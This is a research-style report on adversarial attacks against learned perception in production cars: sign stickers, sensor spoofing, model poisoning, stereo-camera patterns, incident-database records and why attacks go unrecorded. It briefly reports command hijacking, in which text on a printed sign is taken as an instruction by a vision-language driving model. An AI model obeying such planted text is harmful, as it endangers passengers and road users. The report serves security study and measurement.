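# Detecting and reporting attacks on machine-learning components in deployed vehicles

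## Learned components in cars, and what counts as an attack on them

Cars on sale today, and robotaxis in public service, use machine learning to interpret what their sensors pick up. A *learned component* is a part of the vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data, for instance the model that recognises speed-limit signs or the one that finds pedestrians in a camera image. Such models make mistakes on their own, and people can also cause the mistakes on purpose. Computer scientists discovered in 2013 that changing a few pixels of an image in a particular way makes an image recogniser give the wrong label. By 2017 a group of researchers had got a similar result with stickers on a road sign, as Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) recount in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*

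It is harder to find out whether anyone outside research does this to vehicles in ordinary traffic. Public records contain hardly any cases, which could mean that attacks are rare or that nobody recognises and records them. This question concerns *production vehicles*, which companies sell to the public or run in regular public service, rather than research prototypes.

### The learned functions

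*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, matches the functions that carmakers advertise to the techniques behind them. Sign recognition, collision avoidance, lane keeping and automatic parking can all use machine learning. It is used mostly in perception, the step that turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene. Engineers adopted it late for lane finding because the rules they had spent decades writing by hand to spot lane markings worked well. At the time of the report, path planning and vehicle control relied on machine learning much less.

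The same report bases its survey mainly on published research, because carmakers release little about what their cars contain. This limitation still applies, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a given function in a given car uses a learned component.

Carmakers also vary a lot in how much they rely on cameras. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list 8 to 11 exterior cameras for Tesla and no lidar, the sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. For Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi, they list 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. A car without lidar has to get much of its distance information by estimating depth from camera images, which is another task for a learned model.

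Developers have recently also built single models that turn sensor data directly into a driving path or command, and some of these combine vision and language. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) includes such models in its overview of the field. Its example is EMMA, a research model from Waymo, so the overview is not evidence that cars on sale use one.

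### From a camera image to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The camera produces an image, which is a grid of pixels. A detector, usually a neural network, turns the grid into a list of findings, each with a box around a region of the image, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score.

If the car also has lidar, a second detector produces three-dimensional boxes, and the software has to reconcile the two lists. One common method projects each lidar box onto the camera image and measures its overlap with a camera box, which is the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the overlap exceeds a set threshold, the software treats the boxes as one object. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe this method as late fusion in *SoK*. Other designs merge the sensor data earlier, before either detector has produced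 a result. Gupta and Passerone point out that a disturbance in one sensor can then spread into the merged data, whereas late fusion leaves separate results that engineers can check against each other.

Next, a tracker links the detections from successive images and estimates where the pedestrian is heading. The planning software chooses a path and a lower speed, and the control software sends the brake command. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so Khan and colleagues warn that a perception error can pass through the later stages and cause sudden braking or a collision.

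A model's error often doesn't change what the car does. At 50 km/h and 30 images a second, the car moves less than half a metre between images, and a tracker can usually keep track of an object through one missed detection. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that fooled a model failed to change the vehicle's behaviour, largely because their designers had ignored physical constraints such as braking limits, steering rates and sensor positions. An *effective attack* is therefore one that changes what the vehicle does or displays. This includes putting a false speed limit on the dashboard, even if the car keeps its speed, but not merely causing a model to mislabel a few test images.

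### Who is driving, and who could notice

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the human keeps watching the road. These are *driver assistance*: the human remains responsible throughout. (Strictly, SAE puts pure warnings and brief emergency braking at Level 0, but the human is just as responsible there, and people usually call those functions driver assistance too.)

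At Level 3 and above, an *automated driving system* does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must still take over on request. Mercedes-Benz has offered a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, on its S-Class and EQS. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over as long as the vehicle stays within the set conditions. Driverless robotaxis operate at this level. A Level 5 system would work on any road at any time.

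The level of automation largely determines who can notice an error. A driver using Level 2 assistance watches the same road as the cameras. If a roadside sign reads 50 and the dashboard shows 80, the driver can spot the mismatch within seconds, though nothing obliges them to report it. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may be watching a film and miss the sign. In a robotaxi, nobody has the job of watching the road. A passenger may feel a hard stop without knowing why, and only the operating company holds the data showing the wrong output.

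### The definition of an attack

An *attack* is a deliberate act that is meant to make a learned component give a wrong output and that neither the vehicle's owner nor its operator has agreed to. The act counts as an attack even if it fails.

An ordinary error has no attacker behind it. Dede and colleagues describe a system that ignores a stop sign because snow covers part of it, or that stops for a bush leaning slightly over the road. Small inaccuracies in a model, or biases in its training data, can be enough to create a hazard in driver assistance, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction by leaving out failures from flaws such as inaccuracy. A foggy night can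 cause an error without an attack, but Gupta and Passerone class rain, fog and poor light as conditions that can also amplify or mask an attack.

Engineers work to different standards depending on the cause of a failure. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists ISO 26262 for functional safety, which in practice means malfunctions. It also lists ISO/PAS 21448 for performance limits in a system that works as designed, and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. A misread sign falls under ISO/PAS 21448 if snow caused the error and under ISO/SAE 21434 if a person did, but the image may not show which.

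A *vulnerability* is only a weakness, and it can remain in a model for years without anyone exploiting it. A research demonstration shows that a vulnerability is real, using equipment whose owner or operator has agreed to the test.

A conventional hack also differs from an attack on a learned component, because it breaks into the vehicle's software. For example, an intruder who sends a false brake command over the car's internal network bypasses the learned components, whereas someone who alters a road sign targets them without breaking into any software. Calo and colleagues considered whether altering a sign would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and found arguments on both sides. The sign arguably transmits "information" that damages a protected computer. But the person who altered it arguably bypassed no security measure, and a court had already declined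 to apply the law to a gambler who exploited a flaw in a poker machine just by pressing its buttons in a certain order.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports tests on small, low-cost vehicles. Projecting false features threw off the steering but left the computing load normal, whereas flooding the system with network traffic slowed the image rate and barely affected the steering. These tests don't establish that full-size cars would respond the same way. If they do, a technician checking the computer for signs of intrusion after a projection attack would find it running normally.

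### Three routes to a wrong output

An *adversarial input* is an object, marking, light or text that someone has designed so that a model misreads it. The sensor captures the scene accurately, but the model's output is wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, light on a 30 km/h sign caused a classifier to read it as 80. Other inputs cause a detector to miss a pedestrian or report an object that isn't there. Researchers classify all of these as evasion.

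*Sensor spoofing* feeds a sensor a false signal, so the data is wrong before it reaches the model. For example, a spoofed lidar can register an obstacle on an empty road. A detector that then reports the obstacle has processed its data correctly, but its output is wrong.

The remaining route is tampering with training data or model updates, which NIST covers under poisoning and supply-chain attacks. Tampering can make a model worse in general, or make it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests would probably miss the second kind of change. One act of tampering can also affect every vehicle that receives the model, while an altered sign affects only the traffic that passes it. The attacker may well use a conventional break-in, for example into an update server, but this still counts as an attack on the model if the aim is to make it produce a wrong output.

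### Four hard cases

If a teenager sprays a name across a stop sign and a passing car's sign recogniser misses it, the car has made an ordinary error. The teenager acted deliberately and without any car owner's consent, but did so to leave a name, so the condition about aim is not met. In a hypothetical case from Calo and colleagues, the founder of a driverless-car company suspends his own fleet and then defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars will misread them. This case meets every condition. The two signs could leave much the same data in a car's log, because no sensor records the painter's intent. Calo and colleagues also ask whether a person who defaces a sign attempts to attack every car that passes, even those with a human at the wheel. For estimating how often attacks happen, it is simplest to count the sign as one attack, however many cars misread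 it.

A traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet is harder to classify. Whoever puts it there acts on purpose and without consent. Suppose the car stops. If the detector reports a cone directly in front of the windscreen, its output is correct, and the car stops because its planning software is cautious. *Beyond Crash* (2026) points to research on this kind of weakness, in which harmless-looking conditions cause a conservative planner to stop and stay stopped. The case then doesn't meet the condition that the model's output be wrong, so the cone is an obstruction, much like a lorry parked across the lane. Investigators might instead find from the logs that the model had placed the cone on the road some metres ahead, which would be a wrong output. Even so, someone who only wants the car to stop doesn't much care whether the model errs, so "obstruction" seems the better default. Including cones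 would make attacks on robotaxis much easier to find and so affect the count.

Suppose a van driver jams satellite navigation so that his employer cannot track him, and this disrupts the positioning of an automated car in the next lane. He acts deliberately and without the consent of the car's owner, but his jamming doesn't meet the definition because he isn't targeting the car. Even jamming aimed at the car might not meet it, because vehicles often calculate their position with a conventional statistical filter that combines satellite and motion data, and such a filter is not a learned component. The jamming would have to be intended to corrupt a learned model downstream of the filter.

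Finally, suppose a researcher rents a car and tests its sign recognition with an altered sign. The act is deliberate and aims at a wrong output, so whether it is an attack depends on consent. The researcher is operating the car and consents, which makes the test a research demonstration, even if the rental company never heard of it and has a fair complaint under the contract. The answer can change if the sign stays up on a public road after the test, because the owners of other cars that pass it have not consented. Leaving it there to see what would happen is an attack, but forgetting it is not, because the researcher did not mean those cars to misread it.

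### From the act to the public record

A *public record* is a report that outsiders can find, such as a regulator's dataset, an incident database, a court file or a news story. Several steps lie between an attack and a public record of it, and a failure at any step can keep the attack from being recorded. For example, someone might alter a speed-limit sign on a country road so that cars read the limit as higher than it is.

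1. **Attempted.** The sign goes up. A road crew may replace it before any car with sign recognition comes past.
2. **Effective.** A car displays the wrong limit or speeds up. Alternatively the model misreads two images out of forty, the software discards them, and nothing changes.
3. **Noticed.** The driver sees the wrong number, or an engineer finds it in the data. If the driver is watching the road instead of the dashboard, the event may end here.
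4. **Investigated.** Someone asks why it happened. Most drivers who see one wrong speed limit will probably shrug, and a dealer who hears about it may have no means of looking further.
5. **Attributed.** *Attribution* means establishing that a deliberate act caused the wrong output. Finding the culprit is a further step, and attribution does not require it. By the time anyone goes back to the road, the sign may be gone, and the case then goes down as a perception error.
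6. **Reported.** The finding reaches an authority or another body that collects such cases. In the United States a standing order from the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires reports of certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Our country road saw no crash.
7. **Published.** Outsiders can find the case, and it appears as an attack. A confidential filing fails this step, and so does a public entry that reads "vehicle exceeded speed limit".

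Real cases don't have to follow this order. An attacker who posts a video goes almost straight from the attack to publication, and a journalist may publish a suspicion that nobody ever confirms. But when the attacker keeps quiet, someone has to act at every step, and it is often a different person each time. The *recording probability*, *q*, is the chance that a single effective attack is publicly recorded as an attack.

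## What has been demonstrated on production cars, and what is on record

Researchers have caused production cars to miss stop signs, misread speed limits and veer towards the wrong lane. They controlled the cars in these tests, so the results show what an attacker could achieve but not whether any attacker has tried. Evidence of attempted attacks has to come from incident databases, court cases and news reports. The press tends to call both research tests and malicious attacks "hacking", and some databases include both, so distinguishing them takes some care.

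Tests also differ in how much of a car they include. Some researchers test a single machine-learning model on a computer. Others use a simulator, which feeds artificial sensor data to driving software, or a driving framework, which is complete driving software that a research team can install in its own vehicle. Only a test on a car as sold includes everything the manufacturer has put between the machine-learning model and the dashboard or brakes. Such tests are rare. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier studies that used printed stickers or posters to hide or fake real-world traffic signs. Only two of them tested production cars, and each of those tested a single car model.

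### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang and colleagues presented their own tests at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't identify the four, but they list five models that include them: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, giving five pairings of a car with a type of sign it recognised.

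The researchers tried to hide signs from the cars by putting printed stickers on the signs. They used three published methods, which they had to rebuild because none of the original teams had released its code. An outsider cannot inspect the model inside a commercial car, so the researchers designed each sticker against a publicly available "surrogate" model and checked whether the effect carried over to the car. Two surrogates, three methods and five pairings gave 30 combinations, and they drove each one three times. The cars recognised unaltered signs on every pass.

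An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The later timing applied to speed limits because all three cars that read them displayed the new limit only at the moment of passing.

The stickers worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and in none for the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average of 51.6% when a sticker designed against one model was tried on another. In both successful combinations, the stickers hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that reads both stop and speed-limit signs. That car still recognised the 25 mph sign with every sticker tested.

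The original papers were a poor guide to which methods would work. One of the two successful stickers came from a method that had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time, so this car was easier to fool than those models. Another method had transferred 89.8% of the time, and its developers had reported fooling one unnamed production car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations here.

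Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% comes from measuring success differently. Researchers in this field generally count the share of camera images that a model gets wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whether the driver saw the sign. The observed success rate was zero for three of the cars, while two of the six stop-sign combinations worked every time on the fourth, so 6.67% is not the chance that an attack on a given car will succeed.

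The researchers tested only at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof of the car park, and only on sunny afternoons between one and four o'clock. If an attack fails in all three runs, that rules out only a true success rate above about 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these stickers rarely work, although they come from 28 different set-ups. Wang and colleagues considered 30 runs per set-up but calculated that testing each car would then take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

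They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Calling this a minimum seems generous, because it counts all sales of five brands. The researchers tested four cars, and a Camry or Tucson may not have the same camera software as every other model of its brand.

### Why a sign is harder to hide than to fake

Wang and colleagues investigated why the stickers did so badly and found that most of the cars store the signs they detect. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, and waited for up to a minute. When they then drove past the spot where the sign had stood, three of the four cars responded as if it were still there, for example by displaying a speed limit on the dashboard. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars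 kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

Suppose a car with such a memory approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and can first read it from 56 metres away, about four seconds before reaching it. One second of clear view is enough to store the sign, so the car has four chances. If a sticker has a 50% chance of fooling the model in each second, the probability that it hides the sign for all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A fake stop sign has to fool the model only once. If it also has a 50% chance in each second, it fails all four times with a probability of about 6%, so the car will display a non-existent stop sign about 94% of the time. Simply averaging over the camera images would give a success rate of 50% for both attacks.

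In general, if the car can read a sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise what it sees, it has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances. Where *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the attack's success rates on each of them:

- probability of hiding the sign = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ
- probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

If hiding and faking have the same success rate on each chance, their overall success rates can differ by at most 50 percentage points with two chances and 93.8 points with five.

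Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the three hiding methods, RP2, SIB and FTE. They printed the stickers and measured them outdoors, but the targets were research models rather than cars. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of memorisation times.

| Method | Images fooled, same model as the sticker's design | Sign hidden to the end | Images fooled, six other models | Sign hidden to the end |
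|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The RP2 sticker shows how the loss occurs. The model it was designed to attack misclassified every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car that remembers the signs it detects only has to recognise the sign at close range to register it.

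The formula raises the success rate for faking. The SIB method includes a fake sign as well as a hiding sticker, and the fake sign reached 87.6% against the model it was designed for and 64.2% against the others. Wang told his university, UC Irvine (2025), that the memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The team tried only hiding on the four cars, so the evidence that faking is easy on a production car is indirect. It consists of the formula, the results on research models, and the finding that a genuine sign shown for one second stays in memory.

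The results on the cars give reason to doubt that memory was the main protection, since the only car without a memory resisted all six stickers and the car that two stickers fooled has one. The scoring may explain some of this, because a stop sign counted as seen if the car displayed it at any point before passing. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be one major factor. They don't know why one car was so vulnerable, and they can't find out because the software is closed.

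The formula also treats the chances as independent, but a sticker that fools a model from 20 metres will often fool it from 15 too. The more correlated the chances are, the smaller the gap in success rate between hiding and faking. If every chance came out the same way, both attacks in the example would work half the time. In the car tests, every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three, but three runs are too few to show whether the chances are correlated.

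Speed also matters, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph. By the formula, a sticker that works in 90% of one-second chances would hide the sign about 10% of the time on the slow approach and about 66% of the time on the fast one. The low speed on the roof may therefore have protected the cars, and 6.67% could be too low for ordinary roads. Higher speeds also bring blur and vibration, which could spoil a sticker's effect, but the study includes no measurements of this.

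### The demonstrations from 2017 to 2025

IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes the best-known demonstration in this field, which did not involve a car. Researchers from four American universities put stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every test image. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves on about 4,500 signs. The article's reporter assumed that a real car would have something more robust.

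MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) was less cautious, describing the same line of work as having tricked "a self-driving car". Since then, evidence from actual cars has partly supported that description. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the RP2 method, which comes from a 2018 follow-up to that work by largely the same group, hid a stop sign from one production car in one of its ten combinations.

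In March 2019 the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which describes several attacks on the driver assistance of a real Tesla. Stickers on the road caused the lane recognition to steer the car towards oncoming traffic. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla’s Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* adds that the researchers used a similar technique to disrupt the automatic windscreen wipers and separately took over the steering. The steering takeover was a conventional hack, and Tesla said that it had fixed the vulnerability. The company called the attack on the lane recognition unrealistic.

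According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the team had full administrator rights on the Autopilot computer, which then ran software version 18.6.1. A roadside attacker has no such access while preparing an attack. The result applies to that version and is weak evidence about the software Tesla ships today. Members of the same laboratory later contributed to *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a study of lane recognition.

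In 2020 the security firm McAfee showed that a small sticker on a speed limit sign could make production cars speed up. The sticker made the supplier Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system read a 35 mph limit as 85. Two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, used that reading in their cruise control and sped up by 50 mph, according to MIT Technology Review. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could have fooled a human too, and that it did not regard tricking the camera as an attack. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that Mobileye also said autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone and would check them against other data such as crowdsourced maps.

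Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem on that generation of hardware. It had already moved to its own cameras for newer cars, and in McAfee's preliminary tests the same sticker did not work on later Mobileye versions. But the older Teslas could not take the newer hardware, and McAfee's researchers said in 2020 that a sizable number were still on the road. The 2025 results don't contradict McAfee's, because Wang and colleagues tested whether a car misses a sign, not whether it misreads the number. They expect the effect of sign memory on misreadings to depend on whether a later reading overwrites an earlier one, which they leave open.

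In a more recent test from outside the research world, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot at a wall painted to look like a continuing road, and the car failed to detect it. The car also failed to stop for a child-sized dummy behind fog or heavy rain. The OECD's AI incident monitor covers the test in *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), which describes the wall as contrived but treats the failure to stop for the dummy as a malfunction. By the definitions used here, only the wall is an adversarial input, and the test was a demonstration because Rober ran it himself.

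### Results from 2026

A driving model that combines vision and language may take the words on a printed sign as an instruction to itself. The CHAI study (command hijacking against embodied AI) reported success with this kind of attack in 81.8% of its trials against DriveLM, a research model for driving. No production car was tested in those trials. The result will matter for cars on sale to the extent that manufacturers adopt models of this type.

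In September 2026 Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, reported on stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing the views from two lenses. For each point in one image, the software looks for the matching point in the other. Simple repeating patterns can lead it to match the wrong points and so to misjudge how far away a real obstacle is. The team tested the attack at several levels:

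- **Cameras on the market.** They tested two, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, an obstacle could appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.
- **Software and models.** The attack worked on two conventional matching algorithms, and three deep-learning models had a similar weakness. The researchers also evaluated a model that combines stereo images with lidar.
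- **A driving framework.** In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking.
- **A simulator.** In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h.

The tests used commercial cameras and a driving framework, not a car. The half-second result still matters because it shows that a brief disturbance can get past a model and affect braking in a complete driving system. Existing defences did not stop the attack, and the researchers propose a new one that looks for suspicious similarity between possible matches. The conventional algorithms don't learn from data, so using the pattern against a car that relies on one would not be an attack on a learned component.

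### How databases classify a demonstration

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, does not count the stop-sign research as an incident, which it defines as an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The editors explain this rule in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), using the IEEE Spectrum article on the stickers as an example of something that does not qualify because nobody has yet exploited the vulnerability. They introduced a second category, the "issue", for harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. The database lists the IEEE Spectrum article and MIT Technology Review's article on McAfee's test as reports with no incident attached.

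The AI Incident Database originally listed Tencent's test as incident 159. The entry, *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, keeps its number but carries a note that the editors have downgraded it to an issue. According to the database's list of converted entries (AI Incident Database, 2022), they did so because the reports describe a vulnerability and projected harms but no real-world harm. Anyone who counts attacks from an old copy of the database, or by incident number, may therefore count a laboratory's research as an attack.

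*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), published on 1 October, contains the current rules, which still distinguish issues from incidents. A proof of concept that causes no harm is normally an issue, while a specific collision involving an automated driving system is an incident. An attack that exploits a weakness in an AI system and causes harm would also be an incident. If someone altered a sign and passing cars displayed the wrong speed limit, but nothing else happened, the editors would probably not list it as an incident even though the attack had worked. Under the guide, an incident must involve harm, or a chain of events that would readily have led to harm if something outside the system had not intervened.

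The AI Incident Database's standard for unintended errors was looser in older entries. It classifies both *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* and *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* as incidents. In the moon case, the owner filmed the display. A misreading can therefore enter the database without a crash, at least if it is odd enough for a driver to film and its cause is obvious.

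### What people have done to vehicles in traffic

Most of the hostile acts on record against automated vehicles are crude. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo robotaxi and set it on fire with fireworks (Fortune, 2024). Later that year prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for slashing the tyres of Waymo cars over three days. The OECD monitor's entry, *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024), notes that the cars' own cameras recorded him and classifies the damage as harm that has actually occurred. Both incidents are vandalism rather than attacks on a learned component, because neither depended on a model misreading anything.

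Other people have exploited the fact that a robotaxi stops for a person in its way. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Allegedly Stalled During Pedestrian Harassment Incident in San Francisco* describes two men who blocked a car and demanded the passenger's contact details. In a news report in the same database, Waymo called such events exceedingly rare among its 100,000 weekly trips at the time.

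A more violent case followed on 9 May 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Remained Immobilized While Vandals Smashed Vehicle with Passenger Inside*, one man grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while he and another man broke its windows. The passenger asked remote support staff to move the car, but they declined. Two months earlier, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026) had described similar attacks by people hostile to AI and attributed part of the danger to the car's cautious programming.

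The AI Incident Database lists both of its cases as incidents, which fits its rule about causes because a human driver might have driven away and prevented the harm to the passenger. But as far as the entries show, the cars correctly detected a person and stopped, so these cases are obstructions, like the traffic cone on the bonnet.

Interference also doesn't always make a car stop on its own. InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California* describes a pedestrian who ran in front of a Waymo car in Tempe at 3 a.m. The car was driving itself, but the safety driver took over and braked before the man jumped on the bonnet and damaged the windscreen. Here, too, nobody has suggested that he was trying to mislead the car's perception.

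In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, wore a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign, and Waymo cars stopped for it. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) classifies this as a hazard rather than an incident because it could plausibly have led to harm but did not. However, the definition of an attack does not require harm. Carr deliberately tried to make the cars detect his shirt as a stop sign, and nothing in the entry suggests that Waymo had agreed. The attack was effective, since the cars stopped.

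This is a mild example, and it became public because Carr wanted an audience. The evidence for it is thin because the OECD labels its summary as AI-generated, and without the cars' logs an outsider can't be sure whether the cars stopped for the picture or for the man wearing it.

People have deceived machine-learning systems outside traffic for money. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A MITRE fact sheet cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. ATLAS could also include an altered road sign, because MITRE lists access to the physical environment where a model collects its data as one way to gain access to the model.

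A search of the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and news coverage up to early October 2026 found no case other than the T-shirt in which someone deliberately made a production vehicle's learned component misread something on a public road without consent. It found no case in which the aim was to cause a crash or make money. The search did not cover the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA or the individual case studies in ATLAS.

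## How an attack can go unnoticed or be taken for an ordinary error

Suppose someone alters a 50 km/h sign on a country road so that cars read it as 80. A car with Level 2 assistance passes the sign, and its cruise control adopts the limit that its camera reads, as in the two Teslas from McAfee's test. The car accelerates at one metre per second squared. The driver is paying attention and brakes three seconds after the sign, at about 61 km/h. Nothing else happens, so hardly anyone is in a position to know that the attack worked.

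| Moment | Driver | Crash recorder | Manufacturer | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the sign | Sees a slightly scruffy 50 sign, or doesn't look | Holds a few seconds of speed and pedal data in a temporary buffer | Knows nothing | Know nothing |
| Passing it | Sees "80" on the dashboard and feels the car speed up | Buffer contains rising speed with the accelerator pedal untouched | May receive data, if the car sends any | Know nothing |
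| Three seconds later | Brakes | Buffer contains the braking, but without a crash it saves nothing | May learn that the driver intervened | Know nothing, unless a patrol happens to measure the speed |
| A minute later | Puts it down to a glitch | New data has replaced the old | No change | Know nothing |
| A week later | May mention it at a service | Holds nothing about it | May get a complaint with no data attached | May hear that someone vandalised a sign |

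Now suppose that the driver doesn't brake, and the car leaves the road at 80 km/h in a bend half a kilometre past the sign. This time the police come, but they already have a good explanation, because the car was 30 km/h over the limit and the driver is responsible for its speed with Level 2 assistance. The driver may say that the car sped up by itself. To check this, an officer would have to ask what the camera had read on the sign, and then go and look at it.

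### What drivers make of an attack

A driver who corrects an error caused by an attack also prevents the crash that would have led to an investigation, so the attack is less likely to be recorded. The driver could still report it, but would first have to notice that something was wrong and suspect more than a glitch.

*Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, which Zhang, Chen and Xiong presented at a vehicle security symposium in 2023, reports an online survey of 100 American car owners. Participants first looked at pictures of a stop sign and a road surface, each in a clean and an altered version. They could tell the versions apart, but they gave the AI average ratings above the midpoint of the scale even for the altered pictures, so they generally expected it to handle them.

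Each participant then watched one video of about 11 seconds from a simulated drive. In the video shown to 57 people, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it. In the video shown to the other 43, a patch on the road that looked like dirt made the car swerve into an oncoming truck. The participants described what had happened in their own words before the researchers asked whether an intentional attack had caused it. On average, neither group thought it had.

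The two groups missed the attack in different ways. Of the 57 people who watched the stop-sign video, 54 said the car stopped at the sign, and only three described the sign as malicious. Most of them saw nothing they would have reported. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human drivers overshoot stop signs so often that it may not look like a violation. All 43 people who watched the truck video could see that something had gone badly wrong, but 28 of them blamed an error or confusion in the AI. Several took the patch for ice or a wet spot. A real driver with that impression might well complain to the manufacturer, but the complaint would be about how the car handles ice.

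Real drivers might notice more errors than the survey implies. The participants watched an online video rather than driving, and had nothing at stake. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the size and viewing angle of the stop sign may have hidden the alteration. A misread speed limit is easier to catch than a missed stop sign, because the driver can compare the number on the dashboard with the sign. It seems less likely that real drivers would be better at guessing the cause, since the participants remained unconvinced of an attack even when asked about one directly.

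### Errors that the car absorbs

Some attacks are never noticed by the driver. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied how missed stop-sign detections affect a complete driving system. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and calculated how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then ran a full driving system in a simulator and randomly deleted stop-sign detections to match the measured rates.

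The most successful attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs for each attack at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. This was because the car's tracker had already registered the sign by the time the car had to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still recognised one of the altered signs in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

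The 71.2% figure exaggerates how much of the attack the car tolerated. The detector could not find even a clean stop sign from more than 20 metres away. Averaged over all distances, it missed the clean sign about 66% of the time, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. Deleting detections at random also favours the tracker, because a real sticker may hide a sign for many images in a row. The protection also depends on how the attack is designed. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distances, violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

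Still, a clumsy attacker could put up a sign that fools a detector on and off all day without changing how any car behaves. A car that remembers signs, as three of the four on the roof did, is even less likely to react. Such an attack is attempted but not effective, so it doesn't count towards *q*. But failed attempts are often the first warning of an attacker, and these would leave no trace in traffic.

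### A confident answer and no fault code

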